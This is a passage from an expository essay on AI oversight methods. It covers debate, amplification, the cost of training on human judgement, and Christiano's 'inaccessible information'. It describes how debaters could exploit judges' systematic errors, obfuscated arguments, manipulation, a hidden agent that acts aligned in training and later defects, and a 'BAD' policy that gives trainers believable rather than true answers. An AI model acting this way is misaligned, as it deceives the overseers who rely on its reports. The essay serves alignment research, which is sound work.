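The third requirement is stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities that enter the computation must not change the result. This is necessary because training only gets close to the best strategy, so the debater's answers match a slightly altered version of M. The safety case provides no evidence that this requirement is met. It relies on a protocol from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that gives no answer when a question is unstable, so instability would make the system less useful but not less safe.

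Even a perfect S would not be enough if M had a bad structure. A debater might use a word in different senses in different branches, and a judge who sees only the questions at the bottom would miss it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) add in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that debate has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on one another. Five signs that the rival's customers will leave are much weaker evidence if four of them come from the same survey, but a judge who looks at one sign at a time can't tell that they share a source.

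Buhl and colleagues also limit the agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research that don't involve value judgements, because they expect people to be less biased about these. That makes sense for a first safety case, but it excludes much of what made human judgement attractive, such as the manager's score of zero for fraud.

### Mistakes that repeat

Random mistakes by the judge should average out over training, but repeated mistakes don't. Suppose S gets 1% of questions wrong, always the same ones. The bottom level of the takeover tree has 625 questions, so S will be wrong about roughly six of them. If the mistakes were scattered independently, only about one such tree in 500 would have none at the bottom level. Bob can win by steering the debate to a question S gets wrong, even if everything Alice says is true.

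Irving proposes a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob, who tries to refute Alice, may therefore change the judge's answers to up to that fraction of all questions however he likes. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on any small set of human answers, so it would hold whichever errors people actually make. This result holds for debaters with unlimited computing power.

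The fraction is misleading if it is measured on the questions people ordinarily meet, because trained debaters don't ask ordinary questions. People may be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions, but debaters could learn to end most debates on questions from that 1%. Similarly, S might agree with people on 99% of ordinary questions and still fail on most of the ones it has to decide.

Bob's list of marked questions is also too long to write down. Irving suggests taking a snapshot of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and asking it whether to mark each question as it comes up. The protocol resets Cliff every time, so its choices can't shift to suit the debate, and checks random samples to make sure it doesn't mark too many. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid that.

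Wei Dai, a writer on AI alignment, asked how anyone could measure ε without true answers to compare against. He also doubted that many arguments would still work under the rule. Suppose the judge could say whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. Only a tiny fraction of all programs are relevant to it, so Bob could overwrite every relevant answer. Irving replied that more people with more time and expertise can sometimes give better answers, which would provide a rough check on ε. He would set ε partly by how much usefulness would be lost. Wei Dai's example still suggests that the rule is too strict for specialised questions, where only a very small fraction of the judge's answers are relevant.

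There is evidence that judges do make these errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias* (2026), reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods had seemed to succeed. They found that part of that success probably came from the human judges knowing things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether deliberate rhetorical strategies help one side win over human judges, even in debates with known correct answers. It points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one.

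*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proves that its protocol is the best possible for each individual problem, unless one assumes more about how human judgements are structured. Designing better protocols may therefore require knowing more about how people judge.

### Debate with limited computing power

In the prime-counting debate, Alice had to know the right total before the debate began. For very large ranges, no real model could work it out. An honest debater might therefore lose simply because finding the truth would take more computing power than it has.

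Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore designed doubly-efficient debate. For a task that takes T steps, the honest debater needs computation of the order of T log T, only slightly more than doing the task, and still wins against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of the work, Bob points to one mistake, and a person checks that step.

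This applies only to work that people could check in full, given enough time. The manager could use it for a 10,000-page review of the rival's accounts but not for the repricing scheme, unless someone can break the scheme's reasoning into steps that a person can follow.

The debaters in this protocol use what they learned in training to predict what people would say, and only the judge asks real people. In one example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn and tells the model to leave out studies with clear flaws. One debater, Alice, drops a study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would call it flawed. If the other debater, Bob, objects, human raters look at that study. Alice wins if close to 75% of them call it flawed, and otherwise Bob wins.

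Because people disagree, Alice has to work with probabilities, which gives her a new way to lie. She could choose a slightly unlikely outcome at each of a thousand steps and reach a conclusion that is almost impossible overall. The 2018 paper had left this problem open. Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve it by having each debater supply a random number between 0 and 1 at every step. The protocol adds the two numbers and drops the whole-number part, so neither debater controls the result.

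The number of human judgements needed grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the final answer is to small shifts in opinion. If people become one percentage point more likely to say yes, the chance of a given final answer may change by at most K percentage points. The method therefore saves effort only if K is well below the square root of T.

The number of ratings doesn't grow, but it can still be large. With K = 1, the published protocol requires Alice's estimate to be within 1/600 of the raters' verdict and calls for about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The proof doesn't depend on this number being small, and a tighter analysis could probably lower it a lot. But even with standard statistical methods, measuring a proportion near 75% that precisely, with 95% confidence, takes about 260,000 ratings. A developer would presumably get the ratings from S instead, and the guarantee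 would then depend on S again.

Debate uses two debaters because the proof that one is enough doesn't carry over to human judgement. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a weak judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. Its proof turns the problem into equations and tests them at random points. Human judgement can't be turned into equations this way, because one can only ask a person a question and hear the answer. When a computation includes such questions, the theorem can fail, but adding a second, competing debater restores the result.

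Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. They show that a single model can be enough if changing a small fraction ε of the human answers would not change the final answer. The judge can then spot-check a number of answers that grows with 1/ε, instead of checking them all. They think this condition is natural, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on one answer isn't worth much. The condition excludes some important work, such as a contract in which one bad clause could cost millions.

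### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how many bits (single yes-or-no values) of a debate a judge must read to reach the right verdict. They call this minimum the debate query complexity.

The main bound concerns circuits, which are networks of gates. Each gate takes two bits and produces one by a simple rule, such as "yes if both inputs are yes". A circuit can carry out any fixed computation on inputs of a given length. Suppose Alice claims that a circuit's final output is "no" and Bob claims "yes".

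1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, or points to the final gate if Alice wrote "yes" there.
3. The judge reads which gate Bob named, then looks up Alice's value for that gate and for its two inputs.

If the true output is "yes", following every rule produces "yes", so Alice can only write "no" by breaking a rule at some gate. Bob names that gate and wins. If the true output is "no" and Alice has copied every gate correctly, there is no broken gate for Bob to name.

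In a circuit with s gates, it takes log₂ s bits to say which gate Bob means. The judge reads those, one bit for the gate's output and two for its inputs, which makes

log₂ s + 3

bits at most. A circuit with 2²⁰ gates, about a million, needs 20 + 3 = 23. Doubling the circuit adds one bit.

The judge can't do much better. Each bit read can send the judge to one of two places in the input next, so a judge who reads only a few bits can reach only a limited number of places. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least about log₂ n of them, which is about 20 for an input of a million bits.

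The same method applies to the judge's reasoning. In any debate with a polynomial-time judge, that reasoning is itself a computation, so Alice can write it out too and Bob can name a faulty step in it. Every problem that debate can efficiently decide can therefore be decided by a judge who reads only a number of bits proportional to log n.

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. The assumption hardly matters for a circuit of a million gates, because any laptop can recompute the circuit and find the faulty gate, but it matters a great deal for the enormous computations that the general theorem covers. If the debaters' computing power is limited, Alice might offer an obfuscated argument, a false one whose flaw neither side can find, and Bob would be unable to identify the faulty gate.

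The count also measures how much the judge has to read, but not how long the judge has to think. Of the 23 bits, 20 only tell the judge where to look, and the other three take a moment to check. In the takeover debate, though, the disputed step might be whether a gap in the rival's pension fund counts as a debt. The manager's answer is one bit, but reaching it could take a week and an accountant's help. *Debate is efficient with your time* leaves open how the count would change if some steps required human value judgements, or if the judge were a language model whose workings the debaters couldn't inspect.

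## What the detour through a model of a human costs

Imitative amplification trains a model to answer what a person with helpers would come up with, and debate trains a model to answer what would convince the judge. Developers can train on these questions because people can supply the answers. But both questions differ from the pump maker's, which is how to do well over the next five years.

The indirection penalty is the performance that a system loses by optimising a human's judgement of a goal instead of the goal itself. Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher who works on mathematical theories of safe AI, argues that the system loses performance even if it never finds a trick the judge would fall for, because its answers are still limited to what a person would think of or accept. Kosoy compares it with a paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips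 as possible. That AI can use everything it knows to work out directly which plan makes the most paperclips.

One system's goal in this comparison, a number of paperclips or a bank balance, is much easier to specify than the other's, which is everything the pump maker cares about. So the penalty falls mainly on people who want something complicated, and it matters most if they have to compete with systems that pursue something simple.

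### Two plans, one of them good

Invented figures help to separate the losses. A system repeatedly chooses between a good plan and a bad one. Direct optimisation, with a correctly written goal, picks the good plan 90% of the time. The manager reads both plans and approves the good one 75% of the time and the bad one otherwise.

A system that predicts the manager perfectly also chooses the good plan 75% of the time. It loses 15 percentage points although its model of the manager has no errors at all. Now let it predict the manager correctly only 95% of the time, with errors that are independent of the manager's own. It gets the good plan either when the manager is right and the prediction is right, or when the manager is wrong and the prediction is wrong too:

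0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.725

The success rate is 72.5%, which is 17.5 points below direct optimisation. The manager's judgement accounts for 15 of those points and the faulty prediction for the other 2.5, so a better model of the manager can recover only those 2.5 points.

Amplification and debate are attempts to recover some of the 15 points by improving the judge. If helpers raised the manager's accuracy to 85%, the figures would be:

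| Judge | Predicted perfectly | Predicted correctly 95% of the time | Predicted correctly 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager alone | 75% | 72.5% | 70% |
| Manager with helpers | 85% | 81.5% | 78% |

A manager with helpers is probably harder to predict than a manager alone, but adding helpers still looks worthwhile, because prediction accuracy could fall to about 82% before the company's accuracy dropped back to 72.5%. Prediction errors do more harm as the judge improves, though. A 5% error rate lowers the company's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points with the weaker judge and 3.5 with the stronger one, and would have no effect with a judge who tossed a coin.

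These numbers depend on the errors being independent. The success rate would be 70% if every prediction error fell on a case where the manager was right, and 80%, better than the manager, if every one fell where the manager was wrong. There is little reason to expect the higher rate, because training to predict the manager penalises every departure from what the manager would say, including improvements.

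In the imitation version of amplification, the 75% would be the chance that the manager and helpers come up with the good plan themselves. People often recognise good plans they wouldn't have thought of, so the loss is probably larger in this version.

Success rates also don't measure how much can be lost on a single decision. In the pump maker's original table, the manager's favourite plan was worth £25 million and the best honest plan £70 million, a difference of £45 million on one decision. A judge who is right about most plans may still reject the most valuable ones if those tend to be unusual and therefore hard to follow.

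The 90% for direct optimisation, however, assumes that someone wrote the goal down correctly. If a good plan is worth 1, a bad plan is worth 0, and in a fraction d of cases a loophole in the goal leads the system to do harm worth −10, direct optimisation earns 0.9(1 − d) − 10d on average. Once d exceeds about 1.6%, this is less than the 0.725 the company earns with the simulated manager. Using the simulated manager may still not help the company against a competitor, which may not count the harm its own loopholes do to other people.

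The example also leaves out gaming, as Kosoy's argument does. With only two plans, the system has little chance to exploit the judge. A system that searches through 1,000 bad plans, each with an independent 1% chance of wrongly winning approval, will almost certainly find at least one that does. The 2.5-point loss therefore comes from prediction errors that the system isn't searching for, and a strong optimiser could lose far more.

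### What it takes to learn a person

Kosoy told Will Petillo in an interview that more complex concepts take more data points to learn. Human judgement is presumably about as complex as anything a developer would want a model to learn.

A yes-or-no rating carries at most one bit of information. Suppose it takes a million bits, roughly the amount in 20,000 words of plain text, to describe how the manager's judgement differs from what the model already expects. Learning that difference completely would then take at least a million ratings, or about eight years of full-time work at one minute each. The million is a guess, and a useful imitation doesn't need to be complete. Written answers also carry far more information than ratings. And a language model trained on human writing has already learned much of what people have in common, so the developers only need to collect information about the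 remainder. Nobody knows how large the remainder is for judgements about takeovers.

There is also a choice about whether learning burdens the person who answers questions or the people affected by mistakes. Suppose the imitator starts with 2²⁰ (about a million) candidate models of the manager, exactly one of which is right, and each candidate gives a definite answer to every question.

A bold imitator gives whatever answer most of the remaining candidates give. Whenever it is wrong, someone corrects it, and it discards the candidates that were wrong too. Each correction removes at least half of the remaining candidates, so it makes at most 20 mistakes. A cautious imitator asks the manager whenever any two remaining candidates disagree. It never makes a mistake, but each question might rule out only one candidate, so in the worst case it asks 1,048,575 questions. In general, if the manager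 takes K bits to describe, there are 2^K candidates and the bold imitator makes at most K mistakes.

This is encouraging in one way, because the number of mistakes grows with the length of the description and not with the number of candidates. But only the total is limited, and the mistakes can come at any time. Candidates that agree about every pump contract may disagree about takeovers, so the imitator could go for years without a mistake and then make most of its 20 in the week the company starts to buy its rivals. The bold imitator also depends on someone noticing each mistake, which the overseer of a very capable system may be unable to do.

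Kosoy told Petillo that her main objection to imitation is about this kind of change. She wants AI systems that can defend the world against dangerous AI, which would need a superhuman ability to model the world and make long-term plans. A system trained to imitate people has seen no examples of that ability, so it would have to generalise far outside its training data. She thinks it is extremely unclear whether current algorithms can do this without losing whatever alignment they had.

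Amplification is supposed to avoid the jump, because H′, the model that predicts the person, only has to imitate someone dealing with one sub-question. That is a good answer as long as the sub-questions stay familiar. But M's replies change as M improves, and a debater may learn to steer the judge towards unfamiliar questions, so the jump may return as several smaller ones.

The right model also has to be among the candidates. Kosoy argues that present-day neural networks aren't big enough to contain a brain, though they are getting closer. Once they are, a faithful copy of a person will be possible but initially improbable, because learning methods tend to favour short descriptions and its description is long. A more sophisticated reasoner could use the rest of the world as evidence about brains. Brains aren't random, so someone who understood how they evolved could predict some of their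 features without seeing them. Training might therefore favour a predictor that is an agent reasoning about people over one that just behaves like a person.

If so, the long description of a human makes training less safe as well as requiring more data, because an agent that predicts people in order to get something else could give the same answers as a model of a human throughout training and then stop doing so.

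It isn't clear when, or whether, this would happen. Language models that learned mainly from text seemed to solve problems by imitating people who solve problems. It was much easier to get them to solve a problem that way than by making the solution necessary for predicting a person. That is weaker evidence about the models of 2026, which developers also train heavily on problems with checkable answers. Limited computation might also rule out an agent hidden inside the network, because the agent would have to reason within the number of steps the network performs for each answer. Kosoy doubts that this limit helps much, because the agent would probably add little to the already considerable complexity of emulating a brain.

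### Errors in a tree of imitations

In amplification, the simulated human has to be right many times over. Let H′ take all 781 steps in the tree for the takeover question, with an independent 1% chance of error at each, and assume that any error ruins the final answer. The chance of a faultless run is

0.99⁷⁸¹ ≈ 0.0004

or about 0.04%. For a 90% chance, H′ could make only about one error in 7,400 steps. An error here is a departure from what the person would have done, so these errors come on top of the person's own.

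That is close to the worst case, because most mistakes in a large inquiry don't matter. A small mistake about one lease shouldn't change whether the company buys its rival. Suppose instead that a wrong sub-answer spoils the answer above it only one time in five. Each level of the tree has five times as many questions as the level above, but an error there is only a fifth as likely to reach the top. The two effects cancel, so each of the five levels adds about one percentage point to the risk. The final answer then has at least a 95% chance of being unspoiled.

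The same 1% error rate can therefore mean near-certain failure or a fairly reliable answer, depending on how easily errors pass up the tree. There is little evidence about which is typical of real work. Mistakes built up in the book summaries of Wu and colleagues, which suggests that errors in such trees can't be ignored.

The company could also repeat each step and take a majority vote:

| Runs of each step | Error rate per step | Chance of a faultless tree |
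|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.04% |
| 3 | about 1 in 3,400 | 79% |
| 5 | about 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

Running each step five times would take 3,905 steps instead of 781, which is a modest amount of extra computation. Distillation may also remove some random errors, because M learns from many examples and the errors partly average out. But these remedies work only on errors that vary between runs. If H′ wrongly models how the manager thinks about pensions, all five runs will probably contain the same mistake, and M will learn it.

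Random errors in imitating a human may be easy to fix, but only more or better human data can fix systematic ones. Neither fix makes the imitation better than the person being imitated.

### Learning about transistors or about people

All this assumes that the system has to learn a lot about people. A defender of amplification questioned that assumption in *2019 review voting results*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The defender argued that an AI system trained to design better transistors would mainly learn about transistors, or possibly about how people think about transistors, even with a human in the loop.

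On this view, how much a system learns about people depends on the task and on how the developers structure its reasoning. The 2018 puzzles are one extreme, because a short program took the person's place and the system had no person to learn about. Sales and marketing are the other extreme, where the system would learn the most about people. The defender thought much the same was true of debate.

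The defender was replying to a critic who had co-written an essay about the dangers of AI systems that model humans. The critic argued that amplification still rewards a system for predicting a person across a wide range of questions. There might be exceptions, for example if people followed a fixed procedure to answer and knowing about people didn't help to predict the result, but a lot would have to go right. The critic also thought that predicting people was very close to manipulating them, and the defender accepted that the two need many of the same skills.

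They came closer to agreeing about whether amplification rewards manipulation. In M* = Amp(H, M*), the equation for perfectly successful training, the model is the student on one side and the helper on the other. An algorithm that searched directly for a solution could adjust both. It might find sub-answers that push H towards an easily predicted conclusion, which would satisfy the equation without improving the answers. Amplification adjusts only the student at each step and treats the helper's contribution as fixed. The co-author could therefore imagine arguing that amplification done properly gives no incentive to manipulate, though some of that pressure might still affect the model over many rounds.

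The transistor reply seems right that learning to model a person takes little extra effort. A system that designs transistors mostly needs to know physics, and the reviewer's habits are a small addition. For many jobs, a system that optimises directly also needs to know about people. The pump maker's plans depend on customers, competitors and regulators no matter who chooses between the plans, so the detour adds only the effort of modelling this particular manager. The defender added that knowledge of people would help any system a little, if only because the fact that humans decided to build it is informative.

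But the reply concerns the 2.5 points, not the 15. If a better transistor looks wrong to the reviewer, a system trained for the reviewer's approval will predict the rejection and choose something else, however much physics it knows. Learning "how people think about transistors" may even be part of the problem, since a better design might require thinking about them differently.

Transistors are also an unusually favourable example, because engineers can build the design and measure it, so a reviewer who is wrong will soon find out. A reviewer who misjudges a corporate takeover takes years to find out, and may never do so if nobody knows what the alternative would have earned. The reply is therefore strongest for work where measurement could have replaced much of the human judgement.

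The essay's co-author would have liked to use AI only for such work. It may be easier to confirm that a very capable system is thinking only about transistors than to separate its safe thoughts about people from its dangerous ones. Another participant suggested that this is because there is no sharp line between dishonest persuasion and good communication, whereas in a field without people, tricking the judge looks quite different from mastering the subject. The co-author admitted having no realistic plan for getting from better transistors to a safe world. The defender doubted that anyone could build AI without human models in practice, and was not convinced that the risks from human models were comparable to those from AI alignment overall.

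### What distillation saves

Another reply is that the detour adds no computation once training is over. The company then runs only the distilled model M₅, with no separate simulated manager, and M₅ needs no more computation than any other model of the same size.

This is correct about computation at run time, which matters for competitiveness because a company may train a model once and use it billions of times. Training still takes more computation, roughly twice as much per question in the 2018 experiments, and on real tasks it also takes human time. Developers might accept this, particularly if they can spread the extra computation and time over many uses.

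But distillation copies the amplified overseer's limits along with its answers. If the manager with helpers approves the good plan 85% of the time, a perfect distilled copy chooses it 85% of the time. In the other 15% of cases, M₅ may contain the knowledge that would have led to the good plan, but nothing in its training rewarded it for using that knowledge against the manager's judgement. Distillation saves computation without correcting these choices, so this reply doesn't address the main part of the indirection penalty either.

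### Rewards that come from the world

The most direct way to address the 15 points is to stop asking for the judge's opinion in advance. David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued for this in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They call it "prejudgement" when people rate an AI's actions without seeing the consequences. They think this limits how well a system can perform, because a system trained on such ratings can't discover strategies that the raters underestimate.

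They want agents to learn instead from "grounded" rewards, which are signals from the environment. A health assistant might learn from the user's heart rate and sleep, and a materials-design system might learn from the measured strength of what it makes. People can still give grounded feedback if they report on consequences, for example by saying whether a cake tasted good after eating it rather than judging the recipe.

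The two-plan example supports the claim that modelling a human's judgement limits how well a system can perform. A perfect model of the manager stays at 75%, however accurately it represents the business. If the company could try both plans and measure the results, the system could learn to do better than the manager.

A company choosing between two five-year strategies, though, can't try each one thousands of times. Relying on a measurement also brings back the problem that human judgement was meant to solve, since a system rewarded for reported profit can falsify the accounts.

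Silver and Sutton recognise that a single fixed signal can be a poor goal. They suggest that a learned function could choose and combine many measured signals, and that the user's feedback could correct this function when the results are unsatisfactory. This brings back human judgement, but to decide which measurements count rather than which actions to take. The system can then find methods that its users wouldn't have approved beforehand, which is useful but also worrying, since users might object to some of those methods if they understood them. The arrangement also depends on users being able to tell, from what they can see, that something has gone wrong.

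Their argument is therefore strong for tasks with quick, reliable measurements and much weaker for the decisions that amplification and debate were designed for. It does show that competition is likely to come from developers who can measure what they want, since they have good reason to train without a model of a human.

### Can debate stay competitive?

Irving and Wei Dai discussed the same limit in a 2025 exchange about the safety case for debate. Wei Dai worried that training would confront judges with questions unlike any they had seen. A person asked a completely new kind of question may give a confused answer, or may need a long time and careful philosophy to answer well. A model simulating that person would have no better answers to learn from. A debater might also find an unusual input that works on a human judge much as a "jailbreak" works on a language model.

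One suggested safeguard was to keep training the simulated judge after deployment, and to keep the questions asked then similar to those in training. Wei Dai thought this would be hard.

Irving broadly shared the concern. He favoured protocols that report uncertainty when a debate leads too far from the questions people usually get right. This protects the user from a bad answer but leaves them with no answer. He conceded that the method isn't competitive if people mainly need help with questions outside that range and the debaters can't work up to them from familiar ones.

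He suggested that formal methods could extend its reach. People could check a precise specification of part of a subject against their judgement on familiar questions, and later debates could rely on code and proofs for that part. In the pump maker's case, accountants might agree on exact rules for valuing a pension fund, so the judge would no longer need an opinion about pensions. Wei Dai doubted that this would work for philosophical questions. Several formal theories of rational choice and of learning looked good at first but turned out to be flawed, and it takes a long time to become confident in a new one.

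Irving compared such theories to Newton's physics, which is wrong but still useful across a wide range. An AI system might work out a better theory than Newton's that no debate can get the judge to accept. Physicists who have only Newton's theory still know the speeds and distances at which they have tested it. A debater can therefore argue that a question lies outside the tested range, which is easier than establishing the new theory. The system then declines to answer instead of giving a false answer based on the old theory.

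Irving accepts that this limits what people can get from the system, because the AI knows the better theory and they can't use it. He thinks they could often manage with the old theory and some sense of its limits. He makes an exception for cases where success requires the better theory, for instance because several AIs are competing and it gives one of them a decisive edge. Wei Dai objected that people can see where their philosophical theories fail but can't say precisely where they hold. He also thought relying on a flawed theory could be disastrous if adversaries were looking for its weak points.

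In the pump maker's case, a debate might show that nothing the manager knows about pricing covers the repricing scheme. The manager would then have a good reason to turn the scheme down, and the company would forgo £70 million. The company could survive that if its competitors faced the same limit. If one of them let its system reprice every contract without anyone's approval, the company might lose its customers.

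Irving acknowledged that his answer gives up some of the method's usefulness to make it safer. Whether the result is good enough depends on how many important questions fall outside the tested range and on what competitors do. He thought there was a reasonable chance of avoiding the worst case but was not very confident.

### Kosoy's view that the trade-off is inherent

Christiano has treated the penalty as a research problem. If someone found a way to access everything the model knows, an aligned system could plan with the same information as an unaligned one. Kosoy is more pessimistic and thinks safety and performance probably trade off inherently, so that any method for accessing the information would either create a new way to attack the system or add a new performance penalty.

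Training for approval and training on grounded rewards both let a system find plans that people wouldn't have thought of, but they also leave more room for deception or for methods nobody would have approved. Irving's cautious protocols reduce those risks, but they also make the system less able to find such plans.

Other changes have improved a method with little apparent downside. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the honest debater won far more often when the liar had to name one digit in advance. Helpers that raise a manager's accuracy from 75% to 85% would also make the system more useful and harder to fool. So the trade-off can't hold for every change. Kosoy's claim is more plausible for the changes that remain after developers have made improvements like these, but she presents it as likely and doesn't prove it.

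She thinks there is still hope for aligned AI, and proposes securing a period in which people have deployed aligned superhuman systems and nobody has deployed an unaligned system powerful enough to transform the world. The aligned systems would use that time to set up a defence. They would only need to be good enough to finish it before the period ended, whereas Christiano's standard of competitiveness requires them to match the best system that anyone could build without constraints.

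This makes some penalties much more tolerable than others. If an unconstrained system would need one year to develop the defence, a system working at half the speed would need two years of protection, which governments might conceivably arrange. But if the defence depends on knowledge that the aligned system can't use, extra time helps only if people can find another way to obtain that knowledge. Kosoy told Petillo that she expected AI capable of posing an existential risk was multiple decades away, and that the most important use of that time was to develop the mathematical theory that alignment still lacks. Her plan has much less time to work if such AI arrives sooner.

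## Inaccessible information: what a model knows but cannot be trained to report

The pump maker's system predicts that the repricing scheme would earn £70 million, but the company can't use that prediction because nobody can check it. In June 2020, Christiano tried to work out which parts of a model's knowledge it can be trained to report. He thought the difference might be central to AI alignment, because a competitor's system could act on knowledge that a more carefully trained system had to ignore.

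### Checking and transfer

His main example is a model that predicts what a woman called Alice (not the debater) will say next. What she will say is accessible information, because developers can train the model by comparing its predictions with her actual words. To predict her well, the model may build a detailed picture of what she is thinking. But her thoughts are inaccessible information, because nobody can observe them to check the model's statements about them.

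Information can become accessible in two ways:

- **Checking.** Someone can check it, if necessary with the help of other accessible information. Christiano counts anything that people can test even once during training.
- **Transfer.** The simplest model that gives correct accessible information also gives this information correctly.

Christiano defines accessible information as the smallest set closed under two steps. The set starts with what people can check unaided. The first step adds whatever people can check with the help of information already in the set, and the second adds whatever the simplest model supplies along with that information. The steps repeat until they add nothing new, and everything still outside the set is inaccessible. The definition specifies the smallest set because the set of all information is also closed under both steps.

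The pump maker can check a claim about the rival's cash flow against the rival's bank statements. It can find out how customers react to higher prices by raising prices for a random sample of them, but not how the same customers would have reacted if last year's recession hadn't happened, because no experiment can create that condition.

Transfer from short-range forecasts might make long-range forecasts accessible. Suppose developers train a model to predict events a minute, an hour and a day ahead. If the simplest way to do this is an accurate physical simulation, the same simulation may also give correct answers a year ahead. Christiano considered such transfer unreliable and said he didn't know whether long-range forecasts were accessible.

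Christiano thought transfer was unlikely for Alice's thoughts. A model can use a representation of her thoughts to predict her words without describing the thoughts in English. It may have done nearly all the work needed to describe them, but it would still need extra machinery to translate its representation into words. Christiano calls this missing piece the "last mile".

He also gave a more formal version, which he considered less correct. In it, each question is a function f whose value depends on the state of the world, and R(f) is some encoding of the question. The simplest program that turns R(f) into the true answer for every accessible question may also answer other questions. Another question f* is accessible by transfer if some input r* makes that program produce the true answer to f*. In the forecasting example, the encoding could be a number of days. Developers check the program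 on days 1 to 30, and the forecast for a year ahead is accessible by transfer if entering 365 gives the right answer.

Alex Flint, another AI safety researcher, lists Christiano's examples in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020). They include these pairs:

| Accessible | Inaccessible |
|---|---|
| What is on my financial statement? | How much money do I really have? |
| What do I see on my computer screen? | Has someone taken control of my computer? |
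| Will the machine break tomorrow? | Does this part have damage that is hard to see? |
| How will senators vote? | What alliances exist in the senate? |
| Is this argument convincing? | Is this argument correct? |

The last pair describes a debate judge's position, since the judge's verdicts show which arguments are convincing. The boundary between the columns can move, because a better scanner might reveal the damage in the machine. Christiano treats accessibility as a matter of degree and draws a sharp line only to simplify the argument.

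### How models acquire hidden knowledge

A model picks up inaccessible information because it helps with predictions that people do check. Flint imagines a world where people have invented machine learning but not Newton's physics. Astronomers there train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it then predicts the planets' positions accurately. The model has presumably learned something like the law of gravity, but nobody can read the law off its millions of numbers. The astronomers could also train it to explain the motion in words, but since they don't know the law, they could only reward explanations that were short and plausible.

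A commenter objected that the model needn't have discovered Newton's laws, because people predicted positions in the sky long before Newton. This is a fair criticism of the example, since accurate predictions show that a model contains something useful, which might be an elaborate set of circles instead of a law of gravity. The distinction matters when estimating what a company loses, because it can't lose knowledge its model never had. But the general argument still holds if the model uses circles, because the astronomers would have just as much trouble getting an honest description of them.

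Christiano worries more about knowledge that resembles intuition than about scientific theories, which are usually very simple. An experienced programmer may sense that some code will be hard to maintain, and can defend the feeling only by saying that such feelings have usually been right. The pump maker's system might similarly have learned from a million old contracts to sense which customers are about to leave, and no short argument would convey that sense to the manager.

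A track record would help if the manager only wanted to know which customers will leave next month, because the company can wait and count. It helps much less with claims about why they are leaving or what they will do in five years. The manager would have to assume that a system that answers truthfully when the company can check also answers truthfully when the company can't.

### Can anyone rely on transfer?

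One commenter on Christiano's argument questioned this assumption. The simplest model that correctly answers checkable questions might give false or misleading answers to all the others, so the commenter asked why any of its answers to those other questions should count as accessible.

Christiano replied that information counts as accessible only if the model's answer is right, or at least gives real evidence. If transfer leads a model to say that Neptune weighs 100 kilograms, Neptune's weight hasn't become accessible. The commenter accepted the definition but pointed out that it doesn't help a user who can't tell correct transfer from incorrect. Without some guarantee, the user would have to treat both with suspicion.

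The commenter seems right about what a cautious user can do. Under Christiano's definition, a five-year forecast could be accessible even if the manager has no good reason to believe it. The definition is more useful for predicting what will happen if developers train systems and hope they transfer correctly. Some will, and their owners will benefit even if they had no good reason to expect it.

Another commenter suggested creating cases where the developers know the hidden facts. The developers would invent a fact, generate observations from it, show the observations to the model, and train a second model to recover the fact from the first model's internal state. The pump maker could invent thousands of companies with secret debts, generate accounts for each one, and check the second model's answers against those debts. Using the second model on a real rival would still depend on its training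 transferring from invented companies to real ones, though perhaps the gap would be smaller.

### M, M* and BAD

To show why training might not produce honest answers, Christiano compares three policies that a model could follow.

| Policy | "Will Alice accept the offer?" | "Is Alice happy with the offer?" |
|---|---|---|
| M | Gives its best prediction | Gives no useful answer |
| M* | Gives its best prediction | Translates what it knows about her thoughts into words |
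| BAD | Gives its best prediction, because the trainer will check | Gives the answer the trainer will find most believable |

M reports only accessible facts. M* uses the same knowledge but adds the machinery needed to report inaccessible facts too. The developers want M*, and they can easily tell it apart from M because M doesn't give coherent accounts of Alice's feelings. They could therefore reward correct answers to the questions they can check, and plausible and consistent answers to the rest.

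BAD, the instrumental policy, also does well under this scheme. It replaces each question with another one, which is what answer would please the trainer most. Let L(x, y) be the loss, or penalty, that training assigns to answer y on question x. BAD gives the answer with the smallest penalty, so for every question

L(x, BAD(x)) ≤ L(x, M*(x)).

This follows from what BAD does and holds for any penalty the developers choose. They have to be able to calculate the penalty to train with it, so the penalty is accessible. A model that is good at predicting accessible things can therefore learn to predict it.

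The inequality assumes that BAD predicts the penalty perfectly. A weak model can't predict its trainer that well, so honesty may earn it a higher score. Suppose, with invented figures, that the trainer marks true answers as wrong on one question in 200. If M* always answers truthfully, its answers are approved 99.5% of the time. BAD does worse than M* if it predicts the trainer correctly on only 95% of questions, but better if it does so on 99.9%. Christiano expected BAD to match M* by the time models reached human level. He acknowledged that consistency checks and long answers complicate the argument, but thought its main point still held.

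Even if the developers never penalise a true answer, M* only matches the score of a perfect BAD, so something other than the score determines which one training produces.

### Which policy is simpler?

Training tends to favour simpler solutions, and BAD may be simpler than M*. BAD needs only a short instruction to predict the trainer's reaction, while M* needs a way to translate everything the model knows into human language.

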